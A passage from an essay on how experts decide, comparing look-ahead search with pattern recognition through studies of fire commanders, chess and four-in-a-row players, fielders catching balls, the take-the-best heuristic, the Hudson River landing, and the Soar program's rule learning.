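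A narrow search can be a good one. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe mathematical work on how to divide a limited amount of thinking between breadth and depth. In a large decision tree, it is best to examine few options at each level and go deep. Examining more options at each level is slightly better when good outcomes are scarce or when the person can examine very little in total. Good outcomes seem to have been scarce at the overpass, where all four options had serious flaws, so the lieutenant might have done slightly better by thinking of more kinds of equipment before working through any of them. But he couldn't have known that beforehand, and he had little time because the woman was about to fall.

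Klein and colleagues compared what the officers did with several formal models of choice. In Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, a person lists several options, removes those that fail the most important requirement, then moves on to the next requirement until one option is left. This is too slow for a fire, and the remaining option may still be unacceptable. In another kind of model, the person checks one option at a time against a minimum standard for each requirement. This is closer to what the officers did, but they didn't go through lists of standards. They imagined carrying out the action and noticed problems as they came up.

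What counts as trouble depends on the person's goal. The lieutenant rejected the harness because it might have injured the woman or his men. If he had only needed to recover her body, the strain on her back wouldn't have mattered, and the harness might have passed the test. The reasons he gave for rejecting options were about results he wanted to avoid, which is fairly good evidence that he had a represented end. It isn't conclusive, because nobody changed his aim to see whether his choice would change. Still, the rescue fits step 3 of the argument from obstacles. When his stored responses failed, the lieutenant judged results against a target, though he did this for very few actions.

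### What chess players gain by thinking longer

Chess researchers can rate both a player's first idea and the final choice, so they can measure how much this kind of testing improves the choice. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players prepared positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The strongest players tended to pick a favourite move and explore it by what he called *progressive deepening*. They followed a line of moves for a while, went back to the start, and followed it again, going further or trying a different reply. Klein and colleagues thought the fire officers were doing much the same thing. Unlike the officers, a chess player has an opponent, and so must judge each imagined line by the opponent's best reply.

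De Groot's records showed no difference between the thinking of stronger and weaker players, though he had expected one. But when he asked players to look at a position and then reconstruct it, the stronger players put more of the pieces in the right places. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 and added scrambled positions, many of them impossible in a real game. Players reconstructed the legal positions better. Chase and Simon concluded that players store positions as *chunks*, small familiar patterns of pieces, which suggested that chess skill might be mostly recognition.

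Fast games seem to support this. Bruce Burns (2004) studied blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has only five minutes for the whole game, to see how losing most of the time for look-ahead would affect the usual order of strength. The order mostly stayed the same. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time.

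But players also choose better when they think for longer. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players tactical chess problems and compared the moves they preferred after little thought with those they preferred after more. Extra thinking improved the choices of both experts and less skilled players, even on easy problems.

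These findings are compatible because Burns looked at differences between players, while Moxley and colleagues looked at how thinking affects each player's performance. If thinking helps everyone by a similar amount, the players' ranking stays the same, so their results against each other will show almost none of the benefit. Blitz also leaves some time for look-ahead. Five minutes for 40 moves allows seven or eight seconds a move, enough to follow a couple of short lines at 800 milliseconds a step. Strong players may also search better than weak ones in that time, in which case a high correlation between blitz and ordinary ratings wouldn't show that recognition was responsible.

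eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) reported the study by Moxley and colleagues as evidence that people are better off thinking than trusting intuition. That goes too far. Tactical problems have consequences that a player can calculate within a few moves, which is where look-ahead should help most. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, where the consequences are longer-term. The players had to choose a move quickly, then name other candidates, and then give their best choice. Those at lower skill levels had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure. How far someone can rely on a first idea seems to depend on the kind of problem as well as on the person.

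### A game built for measuring look-ahead

In most chess studies, psychologists have to infer look-ahead from what players say or from what happens when someone interrupts them. Chess is too complicated for a model to predict individual players' moves accurately, while the usual laboratory tasks end after a few steps, so nobody can plan deeply in them. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion positions in which play can continue.

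They then wrote a computer model of a player. It starts with a *value function*, a quick estimate of how good a position is:

*V*(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + … + noise

Here *s* is the position, each *f* counts how often one pattern, such as a partly finished row, appears on the board, and each *w* is the weight the player gives to that pattern. The noise is included because people don't always judge the same position the same way.

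The value function alone would be a kind of recognition, since it scores patterns without evaluating what comes next. The model adds look-ahead through *best-first search*, which always extends the line with the highest value so far. Suppose Black is considering two moves, which lead to positions worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model first evaluates White's replies to the 2.3 move. One reply would lower the value to 0.3. White will probably choose it, so Black's first move is now worth only 0.3, and the model switches to the other move. It keeps extending the best line and revising the values of the moves that led to it, until it stops and plays the move with the highest value.

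Two further features make the model play more like a person. *Pruning* removes moves that look much worse than the best one, which shortens the search but can discard a winning line that starts badly. To simulate lapses of attention, the model also randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board before each search, so it can miss a threat as a person can.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately. In games between 40 participants, it predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than picking an empty square at random would. Comparisons with 22 variants showed that the patterns, the search and the lapses were all essential to its predictions. People tended to take longer over a move when the model built a larger search tree (a correlation of 0.35), and they tended to look at the squares it explored (0.54, in a separate group of ten). Observers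 who knew the game could tell the model's play from human play only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence that people looked ahead in a similar way, but it doesn't establish that they followed this particular procedure. The model still failed to predict more than half of their moves.

Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions to see what changes with practice. They measured planning depth as the number of moves, by both players, in the best line of the fitted model's tree. They also analysed the play of 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app.

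| Measure | Five laboratory sessions | Share of the gain in the laboratory | First 100 games on the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning depth | Rose | 36 points | Rose |
| Patterns overlooked | Fell | 46 points | Fell |
| Accuracy of the value function | Fell slightly | −7 points | Rose |
| Playing strength | Rose | 90 points in total | Rose |

The points are on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The three shares don't quite add up to the total, and all of them are uncertain by several points or more. In the laboratory, planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, or one step over the whole experiment. People also played faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning deeper just by taking more time.

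The value function hardly changed in the laboratory, perhaps because participants already had a good idea of which patterns mattered. People on the app started with less accurate weights and improved them. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many important patterns aren't obvious.

In another experiment, the researchers limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it measures how far ahead players look. But players with more time didn't play better, so depth alone doesn't make someone a better player. According to the model, players given 20 seconds also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. It isn't clear why more time would make people less attentive.

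The depth estimates may be too high. The model fits people best with a depth of four to six steps, which is more than participants reported or earlier studies found. This is partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people know better when to stop. A version with a sensible stopping rule gives lower estimates, but depth still increases with practice. Even at a depth of six, the model plans later moves more loosely than the first few.

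The group later tested the model against neural networks, which can find patterns in people's moves that no one has put into a theory. For *Improving a model of human planning via large-scale data* (2022), they trained networks to predict human play using 10,874,547 games. Where the best network predicted moves that the planning model missed, the model was probably leaving something out. Kuperwajs and Schütt used these differences to add three mechanisms to the model, ranging from a simple bias in the opening to changes in how it plans the endgame. The opening bias could well be habit, so even in this game, some moves may involve little planning ahead.

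### Recognition and look-ahead as rival explanations

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, places it in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The evidence from chess is mixed. The memory experiments, studies of eye movements, and at least one study that found no difference in search between experts and novices support recognition, but other studies found that experts search more. Researchers have also tried to disrupt search without affecting recognition, by making players move quickly or count backwards while they think. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, both affected experts more than novices, which would be odd if experts relied on looking ahead less than novices do.

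Neither kind of experiment isolates what it is meant to test very well. Counting backwards may also make it harder to notice patterns. A player who remembers positions better can keep track of an imagined line more easily, so a memory advantage doesn't show that the player searches less.

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognition makes deeper search possible. They asked participants in their expertise experiment to reconstruct board positions from memory, and the better players were better at restoring specifically the patterns that the model uses to judge a position. Someone who sees the important patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. On this view, giving recognition more credit for skill doesn't mean giving search less.

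That seems the most plausible reading of their results, but it may not apply to people like Klein's commanders. The "experts" in the four-in-a-row study had played for only five sessions, or about a hundred games, which is far less practice than a fire officer gets over a career. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a proposal that chess players go from novice to expert through better search, and from expert to grandmaster through better recognition. If so, the four-in-a-row players were still at the stage where search matters most. No model of chess thinking is detailed enough to settle this.

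Recent research has shifted from how far people look ahead to when they do it. One study that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe used 12.5 million online chess games. For each position, the researchers had a chess program choose one move with little calculation and another with a lot, and measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in quality between the two. Players spent more time on positions where thinking had more benefit, and this tendency was stronger in better players. Part of chess skill therefore seems to be knowing when recognising a familiar pattern isn't enough to choose a move. Klein's officers likewise used mental simulation when they doubted that a situation matched one they knew.

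People also save effort within a search. In one task, participants traced a path across a moving lattice of disks and earned more for larger disks. When they had to save effort, they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, rather than judging each step less precisely. In another task, participants had to accept a large loss to reach larger gains later. They considered several branches but tended to stop exploring those that looked unpromising. A commander who stops imagining a course of action as soon as it goes badly might miss a good plan in the same way.

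A theory called *plan-until-habit* explains how a short search can be enough. The person looks a few steps ahead, then relies on a stored impression of how good the situation they would reach usually is. Looking one step further is worthwhile only if it might change the choice enough to justify the time. The four-in-a-row model similarly scores the last position in each line by its patterns. Experience supplies these estimates, as well as the first action to consider.

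But the goal stays the same in all these games. A chess player's sense of which positions are good comes from years of trying to win, and would be a poor guide if he had to lose on purpose. He could still work out where each move led, but he would have to judge the resulting positions differently.

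## How simple rules exploit the environment

Looking ahead takes time, and even a short search requires some idea of how each action would turn out. An expert can sometimes act without looking ahead because a regularity in the environment makes a very simple response work. *Ecological rationality* is the view that a rule is good when it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, explains this view with Herbert Simon's comparison of the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. We can't understand how scissors cut by looking at only one blade.

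Two rules are simple enough to analyze completely. One is for running to catch a ball, and the other is for choosing between two options.

### The angle of a ball in flight

Where a ball lands depends on its speed, its launch angle and air resistance, which a fielder can estimate only crudely. In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) give the example of three balls launched at 45 degrees from 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The first lands 5 metres in front of the fielder, the second reaches him, and the third lands 5 metres behind him. After 0.84 seconds, the balls' paths still look almost the same. Yet by then the fielders in the study had started running in the right direction for 74% of the catches.

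In 1968 Seville Chapman pointed out that the fielder can see something simpler than the landing point. Suppose the ball leaves and returns at the catcher's eye height, air resistance is negligible, and the catcher is standing where the ball will come down. It approaches at horizontal speed *u* and stays in the air for *T* seconds. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the catcher is *u*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle of gaze, α, is the height divided by the distance:

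tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / [*u*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt* / (2*u*)

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If *u* is 20 m/s and the flight lasts 3 seconds, the ball travels 60 metres and the tangent rises by about 0.245 every second. Catchers who stand in the wrong place see something different:

| Time since launch | tan α at the landing point | tan α 5 m too far back | tan α 5 m too far forward |
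| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.280 |
| 2 seconds | 0.491 | 0.392 | 0.654 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.613 | 0.409 | 1.226 |

For the catcher who is too far back, the tangent rises by 0.218 in the first second, 0.174 in the next, and only 0.016 in the half second after that. He can tell from the slowing that he needs to run forward. For the catcher who is too far forward, the rise speeds up, so he can tell that he needs to run back. If he stays where he is, the ball passes over his head after 2.75 seconds. Neither catcher has to know *u*, *g*, *T* or the landing point, because he only has to run so that the tangent keeps rising steadily.

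Chapman's proof ignores air resistance, which can shorten the path of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%. McLeod and Dienes argue that the rule works anyway, for a more general reason. A fielder can miss in two ways. If the ball drops in front of him, the angle of gaze falls to 0°, where the tangent is zero. If it goes over his head, the angle reaches 90°, where the tangent is infinite. A tangent that rises steadily ends up at neither value, so a fielder who can run fast enough to keep it rising steadily will meet the ball. Any steady rate will do, and his running speed can vary as needed.

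Gigerenzer calls this the gaze heuristic, and usually gives a simpler version in which the fielder keeps the angle itself constant. He says this version applies once the ball is high in the air. McLeod and Dienes show that it would be a poor rule from the start of the flight, because a fielder can only hold the angle constant under a rising ball by backing away. If the ball is going to drop in front of him, he then has to run back in.

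### What fielders do

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a cricketer who had played professionally. A bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each of them from 45 metres away, at speeds that varied unpredictably, so that some fell short and others went over their heads. The runs varied widely, with fielders accelerating all the way to distant balls but slowing down towards the end of short runs. The tangent, however, rose at a nearly constant rate throughout. Its acceleration differed reliably from zero, or changed reliably during the run, in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches.

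The fielders were also still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to go. Someone who knew where the ball would land could get there early and wait. To test this, McLeod and Dienes fired some balls at a steeper angle, so that they landed in about the same place but stayed in the air for four seconds instead of three. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball.

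This suggests that fielders don't know where the ball will land, but McLeod and Dienes never asked them, and say that a fielder might know and not use the knowledge. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, describe a rival claim that fielders do use it. On this view, real outfielders, like the baseball star Willie Mays, look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. A third account says that fielders run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, found that for some flights this account didn't predict which way people would run. They admit that nobody knows why people choose one path out of the many that would work.

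The three accounts predict similar runs for ordinary balls, so later researchers used virtual reality to create balls with unusual flights. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. People ran as the steady-tangent rule predicts, not as they would if they had worked out the landing point from a mental model of the flight. Brown University (2010) presented the result as evidence against the popular view that people guide their movements by a model of the world and its physical laws.

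A more recent experiment suggests that people do predict where the ball will land. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) made gravity in a virtual world 10% stronger or weaker than normal. The steady-tangent rule doesn't require a value for gravity, but a person who predicts the landing point has to assume one, and will make a particular kind of mistake if it is wrong. The 11 participants' paths changed with gravity in the way the paper's predictive model implied. The rival model, which keeps the tangent rising steadily and also controls sideways movement, didn't reproduce this pattern even with more freedom to fit the data. Under normal gravity, the two models make nearly the same predictions.

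The predictive model keeps revising its estimate of the landing point as the fielder runs, unlike the one Fink and colleagues tested, which may be why both results can be right. The conditions in the 2025 study may also have encouraged prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, participants had to press a button when they thought it would arrive, and the ball always landed 3 metres from where they started. A professional outfielder who could see the ball throughout might behave differently.

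On either account, the fielder doesn't compare possible runs. But if he could predict where the ball will land, he could also use the prediction to leave it to a team-mate or to warn a spectator. The steady-tangent rule alone wouldn't let him do this, because it works by taking him to the ball.

### Deciding by a single cue

The second rule, *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996, is for judgements. Suppose someone has to guess which of two American cities has more homelessness, and knows a few facts about each, such as whether it has high rents or high unemployment. The person starts with the cue that has most often pointed to the right answer. If that cue distinguishes the two cities, the person chooses by it and ignores everything else. If it doesn't, for example because both cities have high rents, the person tries the next cue, and continues until one distinguishes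 them.

The usual statistical method, multiple regression, gives every cue a weight and adds them all up, so it ought to do better. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two in 1999 on 20 sets of data, with topics from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish, in a competition that Collins, in *Model complexity*, describes. They asked how often each method picked the right option out of two, both for the cases used to set it up and for new cases:

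| Method | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weight for every cue | 73% | 69% |

Regression was the best method at describing data that it had already seen, and the worst at prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain results of this kind by a trade-off between two sources of error. In its standard form, for numerical predictions, it says that

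expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over many samples of the same size. Take-the-best is somewhat biased because it ignores most of the cues and all the relations between them. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Regression has high variance when data are scarce, because it has to estimate a weight for each cue after allowing for all the others, and a few unusual cities can change those weights a lot. Take-the-best only needs the order of the cues, so its predictions are more stable. With small samples, this stability can outweigh the bias.

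How biased take-the-best is depends on the environment. If the ideal weights for four yes-or-no cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Take-the-best, which decides on the first cue that distinguishes the two options, then makes the same choices as a method that weighs every cue correctly. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, the later cues can often outweigh that cue, so ignoring them would cause some errors. The same way of thinking can therefore be right in the first environment and wrong in the second.

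The competition gives less support to relying on one reason than people sometimes claim. Take-the-best beat regression by only three percentage points, and the method that counts every cue equally came within two points of take-the-best. Ordinary regression is also easy to beat with small samples. Statisticians can shrink its weights, and more data would reduce its variance. The results do show that a person can ignore most of the information and predict about as well as someone who weighs all of it.

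### The pilots of flight 1549

Gigerenzer uses a relative of the gaze rule to explain Captain Chesley Sullenberger's decision to land US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River. On 15 January 2009, the plane hit a flock of geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines failed. Sullenberger took over the controls from his co-pilot, Jeffrey Skiles, and everyone survived the landing.

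According to Gigerenzer, the pilots judged whether they could reach an airport by watching how it moved in the windshield. As a plane glides steadily towards a point, the point rises in the windshield if the plane will fall short of it and sinks if the plane will fly over it. Gigerenzer writes that the airport rose, so the pilots knew that they would crash before reaching it.

Gigerenzer's evidence is a television interview in which Skiles said that the judgement was "not so much a mathematical calculation as visual" and described how such points rise and sink. This is good evidence that the pilots knew the rule and that they judged by eye. But in the passage Gigerenzer quotes, Skiles is explaining what happens whenever "you are flying in an airplane". He doesn't say that either of them saw an airport rise in the windshield that day, a detail that Gigerenzer adds.

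The rule also fits the situation badly. It works when a plane is already gliding towards a point ahead. The geese struck while flight 1549 was climbing over the Bronx, north of LaGuardia, so going back meant turning round first. Before turning, a pilot can't tell from the windshield how much height the plane will lose in the turn. The rule would have been more useful for Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, if the pilots could see it.

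According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dramatic details of splash landing* (2009), Sullenberger told investigators a few days after the accident that he had quickly realised he couldn't return to LaGuardia, and that he had also ruled out Teterboro, where he had never flown before. His unfamiliarity with Teterboro, if it influenced him, concerned how hard the landing would have been rather than whether the plane could get there.

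The investigators found that LaGuardia may have been within reach at first. They had pilots fly the same emergency in simulators in Toulouse, and CBS News' *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia* reported that a plane that turned back immediately would have barely made it. But according to Financial Advisor's *Crash investigators pan their casting as villains in Sully*, the investigators thought nobody could have been expected to turn without taking a few seconds to assess the situation, and by then it was too late. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that Airbus, which built the plane, also said a return was technically feasible but the pilots had made the right decision.

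In its final report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The Board was comparing outcomes. A glide that fell just short of a runway in New York would have ended among buildings, while the river was long and clear. Pilots can use the windshield rule to judge whether a plane will reach a point on its present course, but not to decide how large a risk of falling short is worth taking. The pilots may well have used it as one source of information, but the public record gives little reason to think that it determined their decision.

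### What the rules contain in place of a goal

Neither rule includes its goal. The fielder's rule doesn't refer to catching the ball, only to a quantity to watch and a value to keep constant, and he speeds up or slows down whenever the tangent departs from its steady rise. McLeod and Dienes compare the process to a servo, a device that corrects its own errors. In one failed catch in their study, the fielder set off backwards too slowly to reach the ball. He kept accelerating until it passed over his head, because the tangent was still off its steady rise and the rule includes no check on whether a catch is still possible.

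People can judge whether a ball is catchable, but apparently not by the steady-tangent rule. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined a version of the rule that adds the fielder's top speed and acceleration, and concluded that people don't make these judgements that way either.

Like the thermostat with a dial, the fielder's rule keeps something at a set value. Turning the dial changes the temperature in the house, whereas changing the rate at which the fielder lets the tangent rise changes only the run he takes to the same catch. No rate would make him stop 3 metres short to leave the ball to a team-mate.

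A different aim requires a different rule, even when the cue is the same. Sailing instructors teach students to watch the angle to another boat and to change course quickly if it stays constant, because a constant angle means a collision. A hawk chasing a duck uses the same regularity but keeps the angle constant, because it is trying to hit the duck.

The order of cues in take-the-best depends on what is being judged. High rents come first for homelessness because they have been the best guide to it, and a person would have to learn another order to judge crime or air quality. Somebody who wants the city with less homelessness can use the same order and choose the other city.

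Gigerenzer draws a bolder conclusion from the gaze rule. If fielders calculated trajectories, he says, their goal would be to find the landing point and run there, whereas the rule gives them the goal of meeting the ball. "Means can determine ends," he writes, "not just the other way round." He has a point about the subgoal. Fielders don't seem to aim at a place on the grass, and an observer who assumed they did would wrongly predict how they run. But both accounts describe ways to catch the ball, which the fielder already wanted to do before he started running. In Gigerenzer's own scheme, the organism's goals belong to the environment side of the scissors, and a rule is rational to the degree that it attains them. He therefore can't call the rule good without referring to the fielder's goal, even if the fielder can follow the rule without it.

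Step 3 of the argument from obstacles is therefore too strong as it stands. A gust of wind is an unforeseen obstacle, and the fielder copes with it without judging the result of any action against the aim of catching the ball. The rule works despite wind, drag and a late start because they all affect the one quantity he watches. A wall or a team-mate in his path doesn't affect that quantity, so he needs something more than the rule to deal with those.

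### How people choose a rule

Something must also determine when a person uses a rule and which one they use. A fielder runs to catch some balls and leaves others to a teammate, and a person may decide by one cue in one situation and weigh all the cues in another. If choosing a rule means predicting how well each would serve the present goal, the person still has to represent a goal and search among options, but the options are now rules instead of actions. This could also lead to an infinite regress, because the person would need another rule for choosing between rules.

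Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid both problems by making the choice itself a learned habit. SSL stands for strategy selection learning. In this theory a person has an expectancy for each strategy, which is a number that reflects how well it has paid so far, and uses each one with a probability proportional to its expectancy:

*p*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) / [*q*(1) + *q*(2) + …]

Here *q*(*i*) is the expectancy of strategy *i*. Each payoff adds to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Suppose a person starts with 10 for take-the-best and 10 for weighing every cue, so she uses each half of the time. If take-the-best then earns her 5 points, its expectancy rises to 15, and the probability that she uses it next time rises to 15/25, or 60%. She doesn't have to work out why it did well or think about what she wants.

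People do adapt in this way. In Rieskamp and Otto's study, participants chose repeatedly between investments. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, they learned to rely on a fast rule that uses one attribute. Such learning answers the regress for situations that recur with feedback, conditions much like those Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an intuition.

The theory explains much less about how people choose strategies in a new environment. Rieskamp's *The importance of learning when making inferences* (2008) applied it to two earlier experiments. In one, participants didn't foresee which strategy would succeed and only came to use it as the experiment went on. In the other, participants adapted slowly when the environment changed. The theory predicts this slow adaptation because old payoffs keep favouring the old strategy until new ones outweigh them. For a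 first encounter, the theory can draw only on the expectancies a person brings from elsewhere, and it offers little basis for predicting whether they will suit the new case. In later theories, people learn which features of a problem make a strategy work, so they could choose well the first time if they recognised those features. This would help with a new combination of known parts, but not with a problem that fits no known type.

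Learning from rewards also ties the choice of a rule to what worked in the past, but people can evidently change rules faster than this learning allows. A fielder asked to let the next ball drop can do so at once, without a series of rewarded attempts. Everyday examples like this suggest that a mentally represented goal often selects the rule, even when the person then follows the rule without representing a goal. Similarly, in Rasmussen's account, an intention sets off skilled movements.

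The Royal Air Force applied the gaze rule in a new environment around the start of the Second World War, according to a single historical analysis that Gigerenzer cites. Ground controllers were using radar to direct fighters towards German bombers, but they were missing their target of a 90% interception rate despite special calculating devices and increasingly complicated mathematics. An impatient commander showed that he could reach 90% by eye. The scientist Henry Tizard then turned the commander's method into one based on a fixed angle, which controllers learned and used for the rest of the war. They could follow it without thinking about why it worked. But the people who adopted it had an explicit goal, tried several methods and judged them by their results, and they could tolerate failure for a while. A pilot who has just lost both engines can't learn from the results of repeated attempts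 in that situation. He has to rely on a choice he learned elsewhere, or work out where each option would lead.

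## How earlier search is stored as recognition

Experts may respond instantly with an answer that they, or someone before them, first had to work out. In his theory of skill, John Anderson calls the process that turns the results of earlier problem solving into direct responses *knowledge compilation*. Psychologists first saw signs of it in how beginners and experts solve the same physics problem. Chess-playing neural networks now allow a more direct test, because researchers know exactly what search went into training them and can examine their internal computations while they choose a move.

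### Working backward and working forward

*Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) found that novices worked backward from the quantity a problem asked for, while experts worked forward from the quantities it gave. Psychologists at the time still often attributed an expert's skill at solving problems to talent or intuition, and the paper objected that such words only name the skill. Hambrick (1998), in a summary of the paper, quotes its comparison with Molière's physician, who explained the effects of opium by its "dormitive property".

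Suppose a car is moving at 4 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds. How far does it travel in that time? A novice might reason like this:

1. She wants the distance, which is average speed times time. She knows the time but not the average speed.
2. So she wants the average speed, which is halfway between the starting speed and the final speed. She doesn't know the final speed.
3. So she wants the final speed, which is the starting speed plus acceleration times time: 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 m/s.
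4. Now she can go back up. The average speed is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 m/s, and the distance is 7 × 3 = 21 metres.

An expert sees a case of constant acceleration and writes down 10 m/s, 7 m/s and 21 metres, in that order. The novice did the same arithmetic, but she chose each equation based on what she was looking for, and had to remember two unfinished steps while working on the third. The expert could have been following rules that don't involve the distance, such as "if you know the starting speed, the acceleration and the time, work out the final speed." If the problem had asked for the final speed, the novice would have begun with a different equation, while the expert could have begun the same way and stopped earlier.

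The expert still needs the question to know when to stop. He also needs a way to decide what to calculate, since a longer problem allows many calculations that don't help solve it. He seems to decide by recognising the type of problem. According to *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a report on research into physics problems, novices respond to a problem's surface features and experts to its deep structure. Novices also tend not to know when the physics they have learned applies.

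*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes two computer programs, one that models more competent solvers and one that models less competent ones. The programs differ in how they select principles of physics and in how automatically they apply each one. The order in which they applied principles to problems about motion and forces matched people's order well. This supports the contrast in strategy, but it doesn't show how experts came to work that way.

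The contrast isn't universal either. Trafton and Reiser note that beginners learning the programming language LISP tended to reason forward, from the input data to the goal. Textbook exercises are also routine for physicists, who may well return to working from the goal on harder problems.

### Why a goal can get in the way of learning

An experiment with undergraduates in the early 1980s first made John Sweller, a psychologist in Sydney, doubt that novices learn to recognise solutions, as experts do, by searching a lot. The students had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. The solution was always to alternate the moves, so 15, for example, would become 45, then 16, then 48, then 19. The students solved most of the problems, but few noticed the pattern.

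Sweller's explanation was that means-ends analysis uses up attention. A solver must keep in mind the present state, the goal, the difference between them, the moves that might reduce it, and any subgoals she has set. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues that this leaves too little capacity for learning to recognise types of problem, which is what mainly distinguishes experts from novices. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) add that a novice who is busy reducing differences can't attend to the states she has passed through, which she must remember if she is to learn which move suits which state.

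Sweller and his colleagues tested this by removing the goal. A *goal-free problem* about the accelerating car would ask the student to calculate as many quantities as she can, instead of asking for the distance. With no goal to work back from, she works forward from what she knows, as experts do. In Sweller's experiments, novices who practised on goal-free problems learned more than those who practised on ordinary ones. Teachers can do the same in geometry by removing the final question, as Hidayah, Retnowati and Ng did to discourage their students from using means-ends analysis.

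This method suits problems in which only a few quantities can be worked out. A beginner told to derive whatever she can from a long list of facts would probably get lost. But where the method works, it shows that people can learn to respond directly without searching for a way to reach a particular goal, and that they may store little from a successful search. Compilation in people is therefore not automatic, and a theory of it has to explain what gets stored.

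### How the Soar program turns a search into a rule

One detailed theory is a program called Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s as a general model of how a mind solves problems and learns from solving them. Its long-term knowledge consists of "if … then" rules. Suppose a version of Soar is driving to a school and reaches a junction it has never dealt with.

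1. *Proposal.* Its rules propose turning left and turning right. If another rule favoured one of these turns, Soar would simply take it.
2. *Impasse.* No rule favours either turn, so Soar can't go on.
3. *Subgoal.* Soar automatically sets itself the subgoal of deciding between the turns.
4. *Search.* It simulates each turn using its knowledge of the roads. The left turn leads to the school and the right turn leads away from it, so it concludes that left is better.
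5. *Stored rule.* It traces which features of the original situation the conclusion depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new rule: if you are at this junction and going to the school, prefer left.

The next time, the new rule applies at step 1, so Soar reaches no impasse and does no search. The rule leaves out the weather and the time of day because the search never used them, so it also works on later trips that differ in those ways. This lets Soar respond directly to new instances of a known type. Soar can also use several stored rules one after another on a route it has never driven as a whole.

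In this case the rule keeps the goal as a condition. If the destination changes to the hospital, the rule no longer matches, Soar reaches an impasse, and it searches again. Soar therefore represents a goal even on trips where it doesn't search, because changing the destination changes what it does without any relearning. Some stored rules don't include the goal. If Soar had rejected the right turn because a sign forbade it, the search wouldn't have used the destination, so the new rule wouldn't include it. A commander's response to a roof that is about to collapse may be like this, since getting the crew off makes sense under almost any aim. In Rasmussen's rule-based performance, too, the goal is often only implicit in the situation that triggers the rule.

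The rule doesn't record the simulated routes, the rejected turn, or how much better the chosen turn was. If a bridge on the way to the school closes, the rule will keep favouring left until Soar learns otherwise. An expert with rules like this would also have no comparison to report, even if he had once compared the options carefully.

The same thing happens in a formula. Someone who puts the novice's three equations for the car together gets

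distance = *ut* + ½*at*²

where *u* is the starting speed, *a* the acceleration and *t* the time. For the car this is 4 × 3 + ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres, in one step. The final speed and the average speed have disappeared, so the formula is no help to someone who is asked for either of them. Nor does it mention that the acceleration must be constant.

Soar shows that a system can turn its own searches into recognition, but not that people do it this way. Soar also traces what a conclusion depended on in a more orderly way than human memory does, as Sweller's results with students suggest.

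### A chess network trained on a search engine's results

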